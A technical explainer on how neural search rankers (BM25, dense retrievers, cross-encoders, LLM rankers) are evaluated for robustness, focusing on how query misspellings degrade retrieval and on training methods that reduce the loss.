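# Robustness of Neural Search Ranking to Noisy Queries, Distribution Shift and Adversarial Text

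## How search engines rank with language models, and how robustness is measured

Search ranking is the ordering of documents by their relevance to a query. For decades, search engines ranked documents largely by the words they shared with the query. Around 2019, researchers began to build retrieval models on pretrained language models, which are neural networks trained on very large bodies of text to learn the patterns of language. Many search engines now use such models at one or more stages. These models can match a question to an answer that uses different words. They can also fail, sometimes worse than keyword matching does, when a query contains a typing error or unusual wording, when the document collection differs from the training data, or when somebody has written a document to manipulate the ranking. Robustness is the extent to which a model maintains its ranking quality under these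 conditions.

### One query from the search box to the results page

*Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from earlier work, the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The answer is in a passage about the actor Sala Baker, who played "the villain Sauron" in the films. Both texts contain the story's title, but the passage has "villain" where the question has "bad guy".

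A search engine first processes the query. For keyword matching, it usually lower-cases the text, splits it into words and trims each word to its stem, so that "rings" and "ring" count as the same word. For a language model, a tokenizer instead splits the text into subword tokens, the word fragments that the model takes as input. A rare name may become three or four tokens. Some engines also correct the spelling or rewrite the query at this stage.

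First-stage retrieval then searches the whole collection. Much of this research uses MS MARCO, a public Microsoft dataset of web texts and search queries, whose passage version has 8,841,823 passages. The first stage has to narrow a collection of that size to perhaps a hundred or a thousand candidates in a fraction of a second, so it relies on methods that need little computation and on an index the engine built beforehand.

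Reranking applies a slower, more accurate model to only the candidates. An engine may chain several rerankers, each using more computation than the one before and scoring a shorter list. The engine then shows the top results with titles and excerpts, or passes a few of them to another model that finds or writes an answer.

Errors at different stages have different consequences. A good reranker can still move the passage about Sala Baker from position 80 of the candidate list to the top, but no reranker can recover the passage if the first stage misses it.

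### Four kinds of ranking model

BM25, the standard keyword-matching formula, takes in the words of a query and of a document and outputs a number. It involves no neural network. For every query word t that occurs in the document, it adds this amount to the score:

IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is large for words that few documents contain and close to zero for words like "the". The constant k₁ controls how quickly the benefit of repeating a word levels off. With k₁ at 1.2 and a document of average length, one occurrence contributes 1.0 times the IDF, two contribute 1.38 times, ten contribute 1.96 times, and the limit is 2.2 times. The constant b sets the penalty for long documents. BM25 is fast because it uses an inverted index, a table that lists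 the documents containing each word, so the engine can skip documents that have none of the query's words. But BM25 counts only the query's own words, so "bad guy" in a query adds nothing to the score of a passage that says "villain" instead.

A dense retriever works on meaning, or at least on something closer to it. It takes in one text at a time and outputs a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Relevance is then a simple similarity between two vectors, such as their inner product:

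relevance(q, d) = similarity(φ(q), ψ(d))

where φ is the model that encodes queries and ψ the model that encodes documents. Contrastive training shapes these vectors: it pulls a query's vector towards the vectors of relevant documents and pushes it away from others, until questions about bad guys lie near passages about villains. The engine computes all the document vectors in advance. When a query arrives, the model runs once, on the query, and a nearest-neighbour index finds the closest documents.

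However, compressing a whole passage into one vector loses detail. Besides the question about Sauron, Zhao and colleagues give the example "Who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones?", where BM25 found the rare name and the dense retriever missed it. Because the two methods fail on different queries, many engines merge their results, which is called hybrid retrieval.

A cross-encoder takes the query and one document as a single sequence, with a separator between them, and outputs one relevance score. Cross-encoders generally judge relevance better than dense retrievers because every query token can interact with every document token. They are also slow, because each score depends on the query and document together, so the engine can't compute anything before the query arrives. If scoring one pair took a millisecond, scoring all of MS MARCO's passages would take nearly two and a half hours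 per query, while scoring a hundred candidates would take a tenth of a second. ColBERT, a model from 2020, is a compromise that encodes the query and document separately but keeps a vector for every token and compares these vectors at the end.

An LLM ranker is a large language model prompted with an instruction, the query and one or more candidate documents. Depending on the instruction, the model outputs a grade for one document, a choice between two, or an ordering of a whole list. These methods require very different numbers of model calls. Comparing every pair among 100 candidates takes 4,950 calls, while ordering them twenty at a time, in overlapping windows that move up the list by ten, takes nine. Even nine calls take a lot of computation when the model has billions of parameters and generates its answer token by token, so LLM rankers usually work at the end of the pipeline, on the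 shortest list. The prompt also places third-party text next to the operator's instruction, which allows a kind of attack that the other three kinds of model don't face.

### Scoring a ranked list

To evaluate these models, researchers need queries for which people have labelled the relevant documents. Three scores are common in the literature.

Recall@k is the share of a query's relevant documents that appear in the first k results, averaged over all queries. It suits the first stage, which is meant to retrieve every relevant document. Zhao and colleagues point out that some papers on dense retrieval use the same name for a looser measure, the share of queries with at least one relevant text in the top k. The two measures are equal when each query has exactly one relevant document, but they can differ considerably otherwise.

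Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the rank of each query's first relevant result. A query scores 1 divided by that rank, and MRR is the average score over all queries. With a cutoff, as in MRR@100, a query scores zero if no relevant result appears in the top 100.

nDCG@10, the normalised discounted cumulative gain, covers the first ten results and allows for grades of relevance. A document with grade g at rank i contributes

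(2^g − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

and the sum of these contributions, divided by the sum that a perfect ordering would reach, gives a score from 0 to 1.

If a query has a single relevant document, of grade 1, ranking it first gives a DCG of 1 / log₂(2) = 1, which is also the ideal DCG. Ranking it third gives 1 / log₂(4) = 0.5. A drop of only two places therefore lowers nDCG@10 from 1 to 0.5 and the reciprocal rank from 1 to 0.33, even though the document is still on the first page.

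| Rank of the only relevant document | nDCG@10 | Reciprocal rank | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

All three scores depend on relevance labels, but most MS MARCO queries have only one labelled passage, though other passages would probably satisfy the user too. A model loses points if it answers an altered query with a different, equally good passage. Part of any measured drop in quality may therefore be harmless, and the scores alone do not distinguish this part from real damage.

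### What counts as robust

The definition used here comes from Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey that the journal ACM Transactions on Information Systems published in November 2025. It concerns the top K results only, on the ground that users give those most of their attention and click far less further down. Let R(f; D, K) be the average score of a ranking model f over the test set D, under some metric such as nDCG@10. Let D* be a changed test set. The model is δ-robust for that metric if

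| R(f; D, K) − R(f; D*, K) | ≤ δ

that is, if its performance on the original and on the changed set differs by at most a threshold delta.

The operator of a search engine has to choose delta based on how much harm a bad result would do, because the mathematical definition doesn't set it. A model whose nDCG@10 falls from 0.50 to 0.46 is robust at a delta of 0.05 but not at 0.02. The operator of a recipe site can probably accept the larger value. For medical or patent search, which Liu and colleagues list as safety-critical, even 0.02 may be too lenient. A claim that a model is robust is therefore incomplete without a metric and a threshold.

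The survey distinguishes three kinds of robustness by what changes between the two measurements.

**Variance across ordinary queries.** Here nothing changes at all. The test queries come from the same distribution as the training queries, and the condition is that the variance of the per-query scores stays below delta. Imagine two engines with an average score of 0.6. One scores 0.6 on every query; the other scores 1 on six queries out of ten and 0 on the remaining four. Their variances are 0 and 0.24, and four in ten of the second engine's users go away with nothing. (This delta is a bound on a squared quantity, so an operator cannot carry over the number chosen for a difference in averages.)

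In *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured how much performance varied across queries for eleven ranking models, including BM25, ColBERT and a cross-encoder built on BERT, Google's 2018 language model. They divided each query's score by the model's average before calculating the variance, since a weak model would otherwise look consistent just because all its scores are low. BERT and ColBERT had the lowest variance on all three collections, but they still failed often. On MS MARCO's document version, BERT returned no relevant document in its first ten results for 42.5% of queries and ColBERT for 37.9%, compared with 55.6% for BM25.

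Another measure is how easily each document can be found. A document that no plausible query brings into the top K is effectively missing from the collection, which is a serious problem for patent searchers, who have to find every relevant document. Researchers estimate how often each document surfaces over a large set of queries, then summarise the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all documents surface equally often) to 1 (only one document ever surfaces).

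In tests of **distribution shift**, the changed test set contains queries or documents unlike those in the training data: a new subject area, documents that arrived later, new types of question, or new forms of familiar questions. Search engines face such shifts every day. Liu and colleagues cite Google's statement that it has never seen 15% of its daily searches before.

A lower score on a new test set can overstate a model's lack of robustness, because the new set may simply be harder. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, a ColBERT model trained on questions about places had an MRR@100 of 0.432 on such questions and 0.227 on questions about numbers, a loss of 47%. But a ColBERT model trained on number questions reached only 0.325 on them. Measured against that model, the loss from the unfamiliar type of question is 30%, and the rest reflects the difficulty of number questions. The definition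 can also count an improvement as a failure. A ColBERT model trained on questions about persons scored 0.398 on those and 0.456 on questions about places, and the difference of 0.058 exceeds a delta of 0.05.

In an **adversarial attack**, someone adds or alters documents to change the ranking. The changed test set is the original plus these documents, which in published experiments generally number no more than 10% of the original collection. The motive is usually commercial, since a page near the top brings visitors.

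An average over all queries can hide an attack that affects only a few of them. Suppose an attack ruins ten queries in a test set of a thousand, lowering each one's score from 0.6 to zero. The overall average falls by only 0.006, well within any delta that an operator is likely to choose, even though the attack has fully succeeded. Wu and colleagues therefore used other measures for manipulated documents, including the share of queries for which the first result changes.

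The divisions between these kinds of robustness are partly convention. Wu and colleagues counted spelling errors as attacks on the query, alongside manipulated documents. Liu and colleagues treat them as a form of distribution shift, which seems better, since people who mistype a word rarely mean to attack the search engine. *Robust Information Retrieval*, a 2024 tutorial from the same group (Liu, Zhang and colleagues), adds a fourth kind for rare queries and rarely requested documents. These could equally fall under variance, because a rare query is an ordinary query on which models tend to do badly.

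### The drop rate and its limits

Experiments mostly report a relative loss, the drop rate:

drop rate = (clean score − altered score) / clean score

If nDCG@10 is 0.60 on clean queries and 0.45 on altered ones, the drop rate is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. Wu and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so losses in their tables are negative. The drop rate also depends on the metric. For the document that fell from rank 1 to rank 3, it is 50% under nDCG@10, 67% under MRR and zero under recall@10, so drop rates from different papers can be compared only if they use the same metric.

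The drop rate and the threshold delta can give opposite results. A model that goes from 0.80 to 0.72 loses 0.08, or 10% of its original score, while one that goes from 0.20 to 0.14 loses 0.06, or 30%. With delta at 0.07, only the second model passes, even though its drop rate is three times as high.

A more serious limit is that a model can have a low drop rate because its score was low to begin with. Wu and colleagues took queries from MS MARCO, picked a random word in each and made one random error in it by adding, removing, substituting or swapping a letter. A second round added another such error. The table gives MRR@100 for five of their eleven models. DSSM is a small neural network that predates BERT, and LambdaMART combines many decision trees over hand-made features such as BM25 scores.

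| Model | Clean | One error | Two errors | Drop rate, one error | Drop rate, two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSSM | 0.1220 | 0.1210 | 0.1209 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| BM25 | 0.2612 | 0.2004 | 0.1453 | 23.3% | 44.4% |
| LambdaMART | 0.2710 | 0.2353 | 0.2100 | 13.2% | 22.5% |
| BERT | 0.2798 | 0.2026 | 0.1376 | 27.6% | 50.8% |
| ColBERT | 0.3360 | 0.2605 | 0.1640 | 22.5% | 51.2% |

(The paper prints 26.1% for ColBERT with one error, but its own scores give 22.5%.)

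DSSM is a poor choice even though it has by far the lowest drop rate, because BERT ranks better even when queries contain errors. With one error, BERT loses more than a quarter of its score but still scores two-thirds higher than DSSM does on correctly spelled queries. With two errors, BERT loses half its score and still scores higher than DSSM does with none.

The drop rate is still useful, as LambdaMART shows. It starts slightly below BERT, overtakes it after one error, and has the highest score of all eleven models after two. Which of the two an operator should prefer depends on how many queries contain errors. If every faulty query had exactly one error, these figures imply that BERT would have the higher average until about 21% of queries were faulty, and LambdaMART would beyond that. The exact percentage deserves little weight because it comes from random errors on one collection, with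 models that predate LLM rankers. The rerankers also worked from the dataset's official 100 candidates per query, so the scores probably leave out any losses that misspellings would have caused in first-stage retrieval. The same calculation applies to newer models, but it requires the clean score, the altered score and the share of altered queries in real traffic, and the drop rate provides none of these.

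## Why a spelling error disturbs neural retrieval

In experiments by Wu and colleagues, one wrong letter lowered a BERT reranker's score by more than a quarter. Zhuang and Zuccon (2021), in *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, found that BERT handled misspellings less well than expected, and noted that nobody had tested this expectation before. The expectation was plausible because BERT's tokenizer breaks an unknown word into fragments from its vocabulary, so the model always receives some input for it, whereas a keyword index has no entry for a misspelling that occurs in no document.

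### From a wrong letter to different neighbours

Common words are single tokens in BERT's vocabulary. *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers* (Zhuang and Zuccon, 2022) gives the example of "information". Swapping two letters produces "infromation", which the tokenizer splits into the four tokens "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion".

The model has a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. For the correct spelling, it looks up one vector, which training has tied to the meaning of "information". For the misspelling, it looks up four others, the first of which is also the vector for the preposition "in". The model then combines all the tokens of the query, each influencing the others, into a single query vector, so the misspelling changes that vector.

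A misspelling changes the query vector but not the document vectors, which are computed in advance. Suppose the relevant passage lies 20 degrees from the query vector on one side, and an irrelevant passage lies 30 degrees away on the other. Their cosine similarities to the query are 0.94 and 0.87, so the relevant passage ranks first. If the misspelling turns the query vector 10 degrees towards the irrelevant passage, the two similarities swap and the irrelevant passage ranks first. In a collection of millions of passages, many may be close enough to the query to outrank the relevant one after such a shift.

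Zhuang and Zuccon measured how many tokens a spelling error changes by putting one error into each of 6,975 MS MARCO queries, repeating this ten times with different random errors. About 77% of the faulty queries differed from the originals in two or three tokens. The rest were split almost evenly between one changed token and four or more. These queries average seven tokens, so two or three tokens are 29% to 43% of the input. Every error changed at least one token. Even mistyping "apple" as "apply" replaces one token with another, so the model receives a different word.

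The loss in mean reciprocal rank grew with the number of changed tokens. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because long words can break into more pieces and also tend to carry more of a query's meaning. Changing the tokenizer is a better test. When Zhuang and Zuccon replaced it with a network that builds each word's vector from its letters, the retriever lost less on misspelled queries, but a considerable gap remained. Tokenization, which they call the root cause, is clearly a large part of the cause, but a model that reads letters still has to learn that two spellings mean the same thing.

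Some spelling errors change the tokens less than others. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022), in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, give the example of "robustness", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "robust" and "ness". The misspelling "robustnessd" keeps both tokens and adds a "d", so most of the original input stays the same.

### What BM25 and a cross-encoder lose

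The effect of a misspelling on BM25 is easy to work out, because the misspelled word usually adds nothing to the score and the other words add exactly what they did before. Zhuang and Zuccon found the real query "sydeny climate" in MS MARCO. BM25 can still match "climate", but a passage about Sydney no longer scores higher than one about Oslo for naming the right city. If a few documents also contain "sydeny", the word's inverse document frequency is very high and BM25 will probably rank those documents first. The dense retriever, which received "climate" and the fragments of "sydeny" as input, did not return the relevant passage in its first 1,000 results.

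A cross-encoder has an advantage here in principle, because the fragments of a misspelled name can interact with the correctly spelled name in the passage.

Zhuang and Zuccon's 2021 experiments compared all three. They introduced five kinds of error into queries: inserting a random letter, deleting a letter, substituting a random letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, and replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. Each faulty query had one error, in a word of more than three letters. The cross-encoder reranked the dense retriever's results, so it could not recover relevant documents that the retriever had missed.

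| Model | MRR@10, clean | MRR@10, one error | Drop rate | Recall@1000, clean | Recall@1000, one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.187 | 0.120 | 36% | 0.857 | 0.696 |
| Dense retriever (BERT) | 0.296 | 0.141 | 52% | 0.940 | 0.712 |
| Cross-encoder (BERT) | 0.379 | 0.250 | 34% | as above | as above |

The dense retriever lost most of its lead over BM25. The kind of error made little difference to its drop rate, which was 48% for deleted letters and 53% to 54% for the other four kinds.

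Part of the cross-encoder's 34% loss occurs because misspellings keep relevant passages from reaching it. Most queries have one relevant passage, so dividing MRR by recall gives roughly the average reciprocal rank for queries whose passage reached the cross-encoder. That figure falls from 0.40 to 0.35, a loss of only 13%. However, this calculation understates the effect of misspellings on the cross-encoder, because it tends to leave out the queries with the most damaging errors. When Wu and colleagues kept the candidate lists fixed, the BERT cross-encoder lost slightly more than BM25 or ColBERT. The common view that cross-encoders withstand misspellings better than dense retrievers do therefore has some support, but less than the table suggests.

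Campos, Zhai and Magnani (2023), in *Noise-Robust Dense Retrieval via Contrastive Alignment Post Training*, hold that view, citing earlier work, but they tested only dense retrievers. Their retrievers, also BERT models, fell from 71% to 41% in retrieval accuracy on MS MARCO when queries contained typing errors. They too blame BERT's vocabulary. Averaged over all the kinds of alteration they tried, accuracy fell far less on the long questions of a trivia dataset than on MS MARCO's short ones, presumably because more correct words remained. Retrieving 200 passages instead of 20 roughly halved the loss, so many of the missing passages had only moved down the list.

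How much such losses harm a search engine depends on how often its users misspell queries. Zhuang (2023), in *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-Training for Robust Dense Retrieval*, calls misspelled queries "a significant portion of query traffic in commercial search engines", which is too vague for an operator to work out which of two models would suit its traffic better. An operator can't get the rate from MS MARCO either, because Zhuang and Zuccon found few errors in it in 2021 and suspected that its curators had removed most of them by hand. An operator who wants a usable figure has to count the errors in its own logs.

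### Which misspelled words do most harm

An error in "the" matters less than an error in a name. In the 2021 experiments, about 300 of the 6,980 faulty queries did better than the originals, generally because the error fell on an unimportant word. Queries with large losses often had an error in a word essential to what the user wanted.

Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas examined this more closely with a BERT dense retriever. They gave each eligible word a 20% chance of an error, drawn from random letter changes, keyboard slips and a dictionary of common misspellings. In one test every word was eligible. Another excluded stopwords, very common words such as "was" and "the". A third allowed errors only in phrases that the question shared with its relevant passage, typically names of people, places or things, such as "president of the united states". The results on MS MARCO were as follows.

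| Where errors could fall | MRR@10 | Drop rate | Recall@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.281 | – | 0.934 |
| Any word | 0.151 | 46% | 0.740 |
| Any word except stopwords | 0.118 | 58% | 0.662 |
| Phrases shared with the relevant passage | 0.105 | 63% | 0.597 |

Each word had the same chance of an error in every test, so the last two tests presumably contained fewer errors than the first, yet they did more damage. Most experiments use random errors and therefore underestimate the damage when a user mistypes the one word that matters. People may well mistype unfamiliar names more often than common words such as "was".

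Retrieval was also worse when the misspelled word was rare in the training questions. Part of this effect may have nothing to do with spelling, since dense retrievers can miss even correctly spelled rare names. But the effect of rarity would help to explain the table, because names vary more between training and test questions than ordinary words do.

Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas found that deleting a misspelled word worked well if the word was unimportant, but the retriever did better with important words left in, even misspelled. They measured a word's importance by its share of the summed inverse document frequencies of all the words in the question. They attribute the benefit of keeping important words to fragments that survive the error, as in "robustnessd". A misspelled "Lincoln" in "Where was president Lincoln born?" can still carry some information, whereas without it the question could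 be about any president.

### Dense retrievers built on large language models

The models in those experiments are now several generations old. In April 2026, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues ran similar tests on eight dense retrievers in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*. Two are smaller BERT-type models, Contriever (2022) and BGE-M3 (2024). The other six use large language models to produce the vectors and take a short task instruction along with the query. Three of these (Qwen3, Linq and GTE) are for general use, and the other three (ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed) are trained for queries that take some reasoning to connect with a relevant document.

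The queries came from four English datasets:

- MS MARCO, with short web queries averaging 6 words
- Natural Questions, with questions from Google's search logs, averaging 9 words
- FiQA, with questions about finance, averaging 11 words
- HotpotQA, with questions that require facts from more than one document, averaging 18 words

Li and colleagues altered the queries in five ways: misspelling a word, swapping two words, substituting a synonym, paraphrasing the query, and removing its stopwords. For misspellings they used Zhuang and Zuccon's generator, with one error per query in a word of more than three letters. For example, "party" became "paryt" in "Who is the leader of the ontario pc party". They repeated each test with five random seeds to avoid relying on one draw of errors, and reported the average drop rate in nDCG@10.

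The table gives their approximate drop rates for misspellings on MS MARCO beside the clean scores. The last column is calculated from the other two, so it is also approximate.

| Retriever | Parameters | Clean nDCG@10 | Drop rate | nDCG@10 with one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 110 million | 0.407 | 42% | 0.24 |
| BGE-M3 | 561 million | 0.384 | 17% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3, Linq, GTE | 7–8 billion | 0.437–0.460 | 6–12% | 0.38–0.43 |
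| DIVER | 4 billion | 0.314 | 27% | 0.23 |
| ReasonEmbed | 8 billion | 0.323 | 27% | 0.24 |

The three general LLM retrievers do about as well on misspelled queries as the two smaller models do on clean ones. Their losses are much smaller than the 52% loss of 2021, though that figure used MRR@10. DIVER and ReasonEmbed lose 27% and also start from lower clean scores, so they only match Contriever on misspelled queries. Li and colleagues call that loss comparable to BGE-M3's 17%, although it is ten percentage points larger.

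The study didn't test BM25 on misspelled queries, so it can't show directly whether misspellings still hurt keyword matching less than dense retrieval. BM25 scored 0.218 on the clean MS MARCO queries, which is lower than every score in the table for misspelled queries. On this dataset, an operator would therefore gain nothing by switching to BM25 alone because of typing errors.

The models differed less on Natural Questions, although Contriever was again the worst, at about 24%. Query length is probably part of the reason, since one faulty word in nine leaves more of the query intact than one in six. FiQA also separated the models poorly, and its results varied more from seed to seed.

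The general LLM retrievers lose little, even though they also take subword tokens as input and a misspelling still breaks words into odd fragments. One proposed explanation is that they were trained on enormous amounts of web text, which is full of typing errors, so their training data included many of these fragments in contexts that make the intended word clear. Li and colleagues say their results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

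One of their own results suggests that pretraining can't fully explain robustness. ReasonEmbed and the Qwen3 retriever both build on Qwen3 language models and have 8 billion parameters, yet ReasonEmbed loses more than twice as much. If robustness does come from pretraining, the later training that turns a language model into a retriever seems able to undo much of it. A proper test would require pretraining two otherwise identical models, one of them on web text with the errors corrected, which would be very expensive.

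Larger retrievers are more robust to misspellings, at least within one model family. On Natural Questions, the drop rate for misspellings was 17.4% for the Qwen3 retriever with 0.6 billion parameters and 10.1% for the one with 8 billion. ReasonEmbed again shows that size alone does not guarantee robustness.

How the vectors are arranged may also matter. Li and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between random pairs of document vectors for seven retrievers (all but Contriever). A high average means that the vectors crowd into a narrow range of directions. Retrievers with more crowded vectors tended to lose more performance to misspellings, with a correlation of 0.92 on Natural Questions and 0.91 on MS MARCO. This fits the geometry, since a small turn of the query vector should carry it past more documents when their vectors are close together.

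But training the smallest Qwen3 model to spread its vectors out lowered the average similarity on FiQA from 0.80 to 0.14 without consistently improving robustness. Crowding may be a symptom of whatever makes a retriever fragile. Because the correlation comes from only seven models, crowding is best treated as a warning sign when choosing a retriever.

### How realistic the synthetic errors are

Nearly all these figures come from program-generated errors. Most people do not mistype by inserting a random letter anywhere in a word, as in Zhuang and Zuccon's example of "tyapo" for "typo". In 2022, Zhuang and Zuccon therefore collected 60 real misspelled queries from the log of a large search engine, paired each with its corrected form, and had people judge the relevance of passages. These pairs are a useful check, but there are too few to compare many models or kinds of error.

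Another approach is to generate typos that resemble human ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MULTYPO, a typo generator for twelve languages. It replaces a letter only with one directly to its left or right on that language's keyboard. It swaps two letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them, because such swaps happen when the hands get out of sync. Longer words receive more errors, and the first letter never changes.

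At least 15 people per language judged whether the errors in 30 sentences looked natural. Half the sentences came from MULTYPO and half from a naive generator that performs the same operations but ignores the keyboard layout. In English, people judged the errors natural in an average of 10 of the 15 MULTYPO sentences and fewer than 5 of the 15 naive ones. MULTYPO did significantly better in eleven of the twelve languages, all except Arabic.

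The realism of spelling errors affected a model's score on one task but made little difference on two others. The researchers tested a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters on tasks that did not involve retrieval, using text with errors from the naive generator, errors from MULTYPO, and real edits from Wikipedia's revision history. With errors in 10% of words, the model scored 46.9 on school mathematics problems with naive errors, 53.3 with the Wikipedia edits and 53.8 with MULTYPO. On translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, scores for the three sources differed by less than two points.

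The paper says that MULTYPO's effect generally lies between those of the other two, but in its results the model scored highest with MULTYPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, so MULTYPO's errors were usually the mildest of the three. With errors in 70% of words, the mathematics score was 38.8 with MULTYPO and 16.4 with the Wikipedia edits. Some of those edits do more than a typing error would, replacing a word with another of different meaning, so they may overstate the harm of real typing errors. Still, errors that look natural to people aren't necessarily as harmful as real ones.

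The direction of the bias in retrieval is therefore uncertain. Random letters may make the drop rates in the 2021 and 2026 experiments too high, but the random choice of word probably makes them too low for queries in which the misspelled word is a name. The ranking of the models in Li and colleagues' study is likely to be more reliable than the exact percentages, since every model was tested on the same kind of error.

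MULTYPO models only physical keyboards, but many people search from phones, where fingers slip differently and autocorrect can replace a mistyped word with a correctly spelled word the user didn't intend. It also doesn't cover Chinese, which people usually type through a phonetic system.

The harm done by spelling errors also varies by language, which English-only tests like those of Li and colleagues can't detect. When Zhao and colleagues put errors in 10% of words, Qwen models lost an average of 5.6% of their score in English and 17.5% in Bengali. These tasks were again not retrieval, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a retriever that loses 6% to 12% on English queries will lose as little in other languages.

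## Training retrieval models to withstand spelling errors

BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and the MS MARCO queries used to fine-tune it as a dense retriever contain few errors, so a misspelled query is unlike most of its training data. Researchers have tried adding misspelled text to the training queries, the loss function, the language model's pretraining, and a late training stage that adjusts only the query encoder.

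Most of these methods build on the ordinary contrastive loss. For a query q with a relevant passage p⁺ and irrelevant passages p⁻, it is

L(q) = −log [ exp s(q, p⁺) / (exp s(q, p⁺) + Σ exp s(q, p⁻)) ]

where s is the similarity of two vectors. The fraction is the relevant passage's share of the total, and the loss reaches zero when that share is 1. In Zhuang and Zuccon's 2022 experiments, each query had one relevant passage and 127 irrelevant ones. Seven came from BM25's top 200 for that query and 120 from the other queries in the same training batch.

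### Misspelling some of the training queries

Data augmentation keeps this loss but changes the training queries. Zhuang and Zuccon proposed it for retrieval in 2021. In the version that Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas tested a year later, each training query has a 50% chance of being replaced with a misspelled version. The relevant passage stays the same, so the model has to place a query containing "infromation" near the passages that answer questions about information.

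Their results on MS MARCO are in the table below, with those of a method called query alignment. All scores are MRR@10.

| Training | Clean queries | Errors in any word | Errors in phrases shared with the relevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.281 | 0.151 | 0.105 |
| Augmentation | 0.283 | 0.220 | 0.165 |
| Query alignment | 0.290 | 0.194 | 0.124 |
| Both | 0.291 | 0.228 | 0.176 |

Augmentation alone recovers about half of what errors in random words cost, at no cost on clean queries.

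### Pulling the misspelled query towards the clean one

Query alignment adds a second contrastive loss, which compares queries with each other instead of with passages:

L_align(q) = −log [ exp s(q, q′) / (exp s(q, q′) + Σ exp s(q, q⁻)) ]

Here q′ is a misspelled form of q, and the q⁻ are other queries. Lowering this loss moves q and q′ closer together and away from the other queries. Used alone, it recovers less of the lost performance than augmentation does, presumably because it never pairs a misspelled query with a passage. Combining the two gives the best scores in the table, but the gain over augmentation alone is only 0.008 for errors in random words.

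Misspelled names remain difficult. When the errors fall in phrases shared with the relevant passage, the combined method scores 40% lower than it does on clean queries. All the models were trained on errors in random words, so this test also measures how well they handle errors that fall mostly on important words. The combined method's lead over the others grew as the misspelled word became rarer in the training questions.

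Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas found that the combined method did consistently better on misspelled queries than the ordinary retriever did on the same queries with the misspelled words deleted. This suggests that the combined method recovers some of the misspelled word's meaning, and doesn't only learn to ignore odd fragments, which could be enough to do fairly well. The comparison is slightly unfair because the ordinary retriever was not trained on incomplete queries.

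Every query has many possible misspellings, and the alignment loss uses one at a time. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*, used up to 40 at once:

L_multi(q) = −(1/K) Σₖ log [ exp s(q, q′ₖ) / (exp s(q, q′ₖ) + Σ exp s(q, q⁻)) ]

This loss is the average of the single-form loss over K misspellings. Picking one misspelling at random in each training step gives the same value on average, so the new loss should mainly make each step less noisy. The gain was accordingly small. MRR@10 on misspelled MS MARCO queries rose from 0.170 to 0.178 and recall@1000 from 0.787 to 0.811, while the clean score barely changed. The 2022 scores were measured with different spelling errors in the test queries, so 0.170 isn't comparable with the 0.194 in the table. The 40 misspellings also use more GPU memory.

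### Self-teaching and CharacterBERT

A retriever usually ranks passages well for the clean query, so Zhuang and Zuccon used that ranking as the target for the misspelled one. They call the method self-teaching because a single model acts as both teacher and student. The model scores the same list of passages for the clean query and for the misspelled one. A softmax function then converts each set of scores into shares that add up to 1. With S for the clean query's shares and S′ for the misspelled query's, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

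L_KL = Σ S′(p) × log( S′(p) / S(p) )

The sum runs over the passages, and it is zero only when the two distributions match.

This invented example has three documents, of which A is relevant. The last two columns are for the misspelled query after further training.

| Document | Clean: score | Clean: share | Misspelled: score | Misspelled: share | Later: score | Later: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
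| A | 4 | 0.844 | 2 | 0.245 | 3 | 0.665 |
| B | 2 | 0.114 | 3 | 0.665 | 2 | 0.245 |
| C | 1 | 0.042 | 1 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.090 |

At first, the misspelling puts B ahead of A. With natural logarithms, the loss is

0.245 × log(0.245/0.844) + 0.665 × log(0.665/0.114) + 0.090 × log(0.090/0.042) = −0.30 + 1.17 + 0.07 = 0.94

Nearly all of it comes from B, whose share is far larger than it is for the clean query. In the later columns, A ranks first again and the loss is down to 0.10, although A's share is still too small.

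The KL loss contains no information about relevance. If the model ranked B first for the clean query, self-teaching would train it to rank B first for the misspelled query too. The full loss therefore includes the ordinary contrastive loss on the clean query. Zhuang and Zuccon also treat the clean shares as fixed when they compute the KL loss, since the model could otherwise lower it by ranking clean queries worse. They found that this made training more stable and the results slightly better. (Zhuang later wrote the divergence the other way round, as Σ S × log(S/S′), which gives 0.81 at the start of the example. It is also zero only when the shares match.)

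Self-teaching works with any dense retriever. Zhuang and Zuccon combined it with CharacterBERT, a version of BERT without the subword tokenizer. CharacterBERT looks up a vector for each letter of a word, and a small convolutional network that responds to short letter patterns merges these vectors into one for the word. A misspelled word therefore enters the model as one vector instead of several unrelated fragments. CharacterBERT has to encode the passages as well. When Zhuang and Zuccon used it only for queries and kept BERT for passages, results were significantly worse, possibly because two such different encoders are hard to align.

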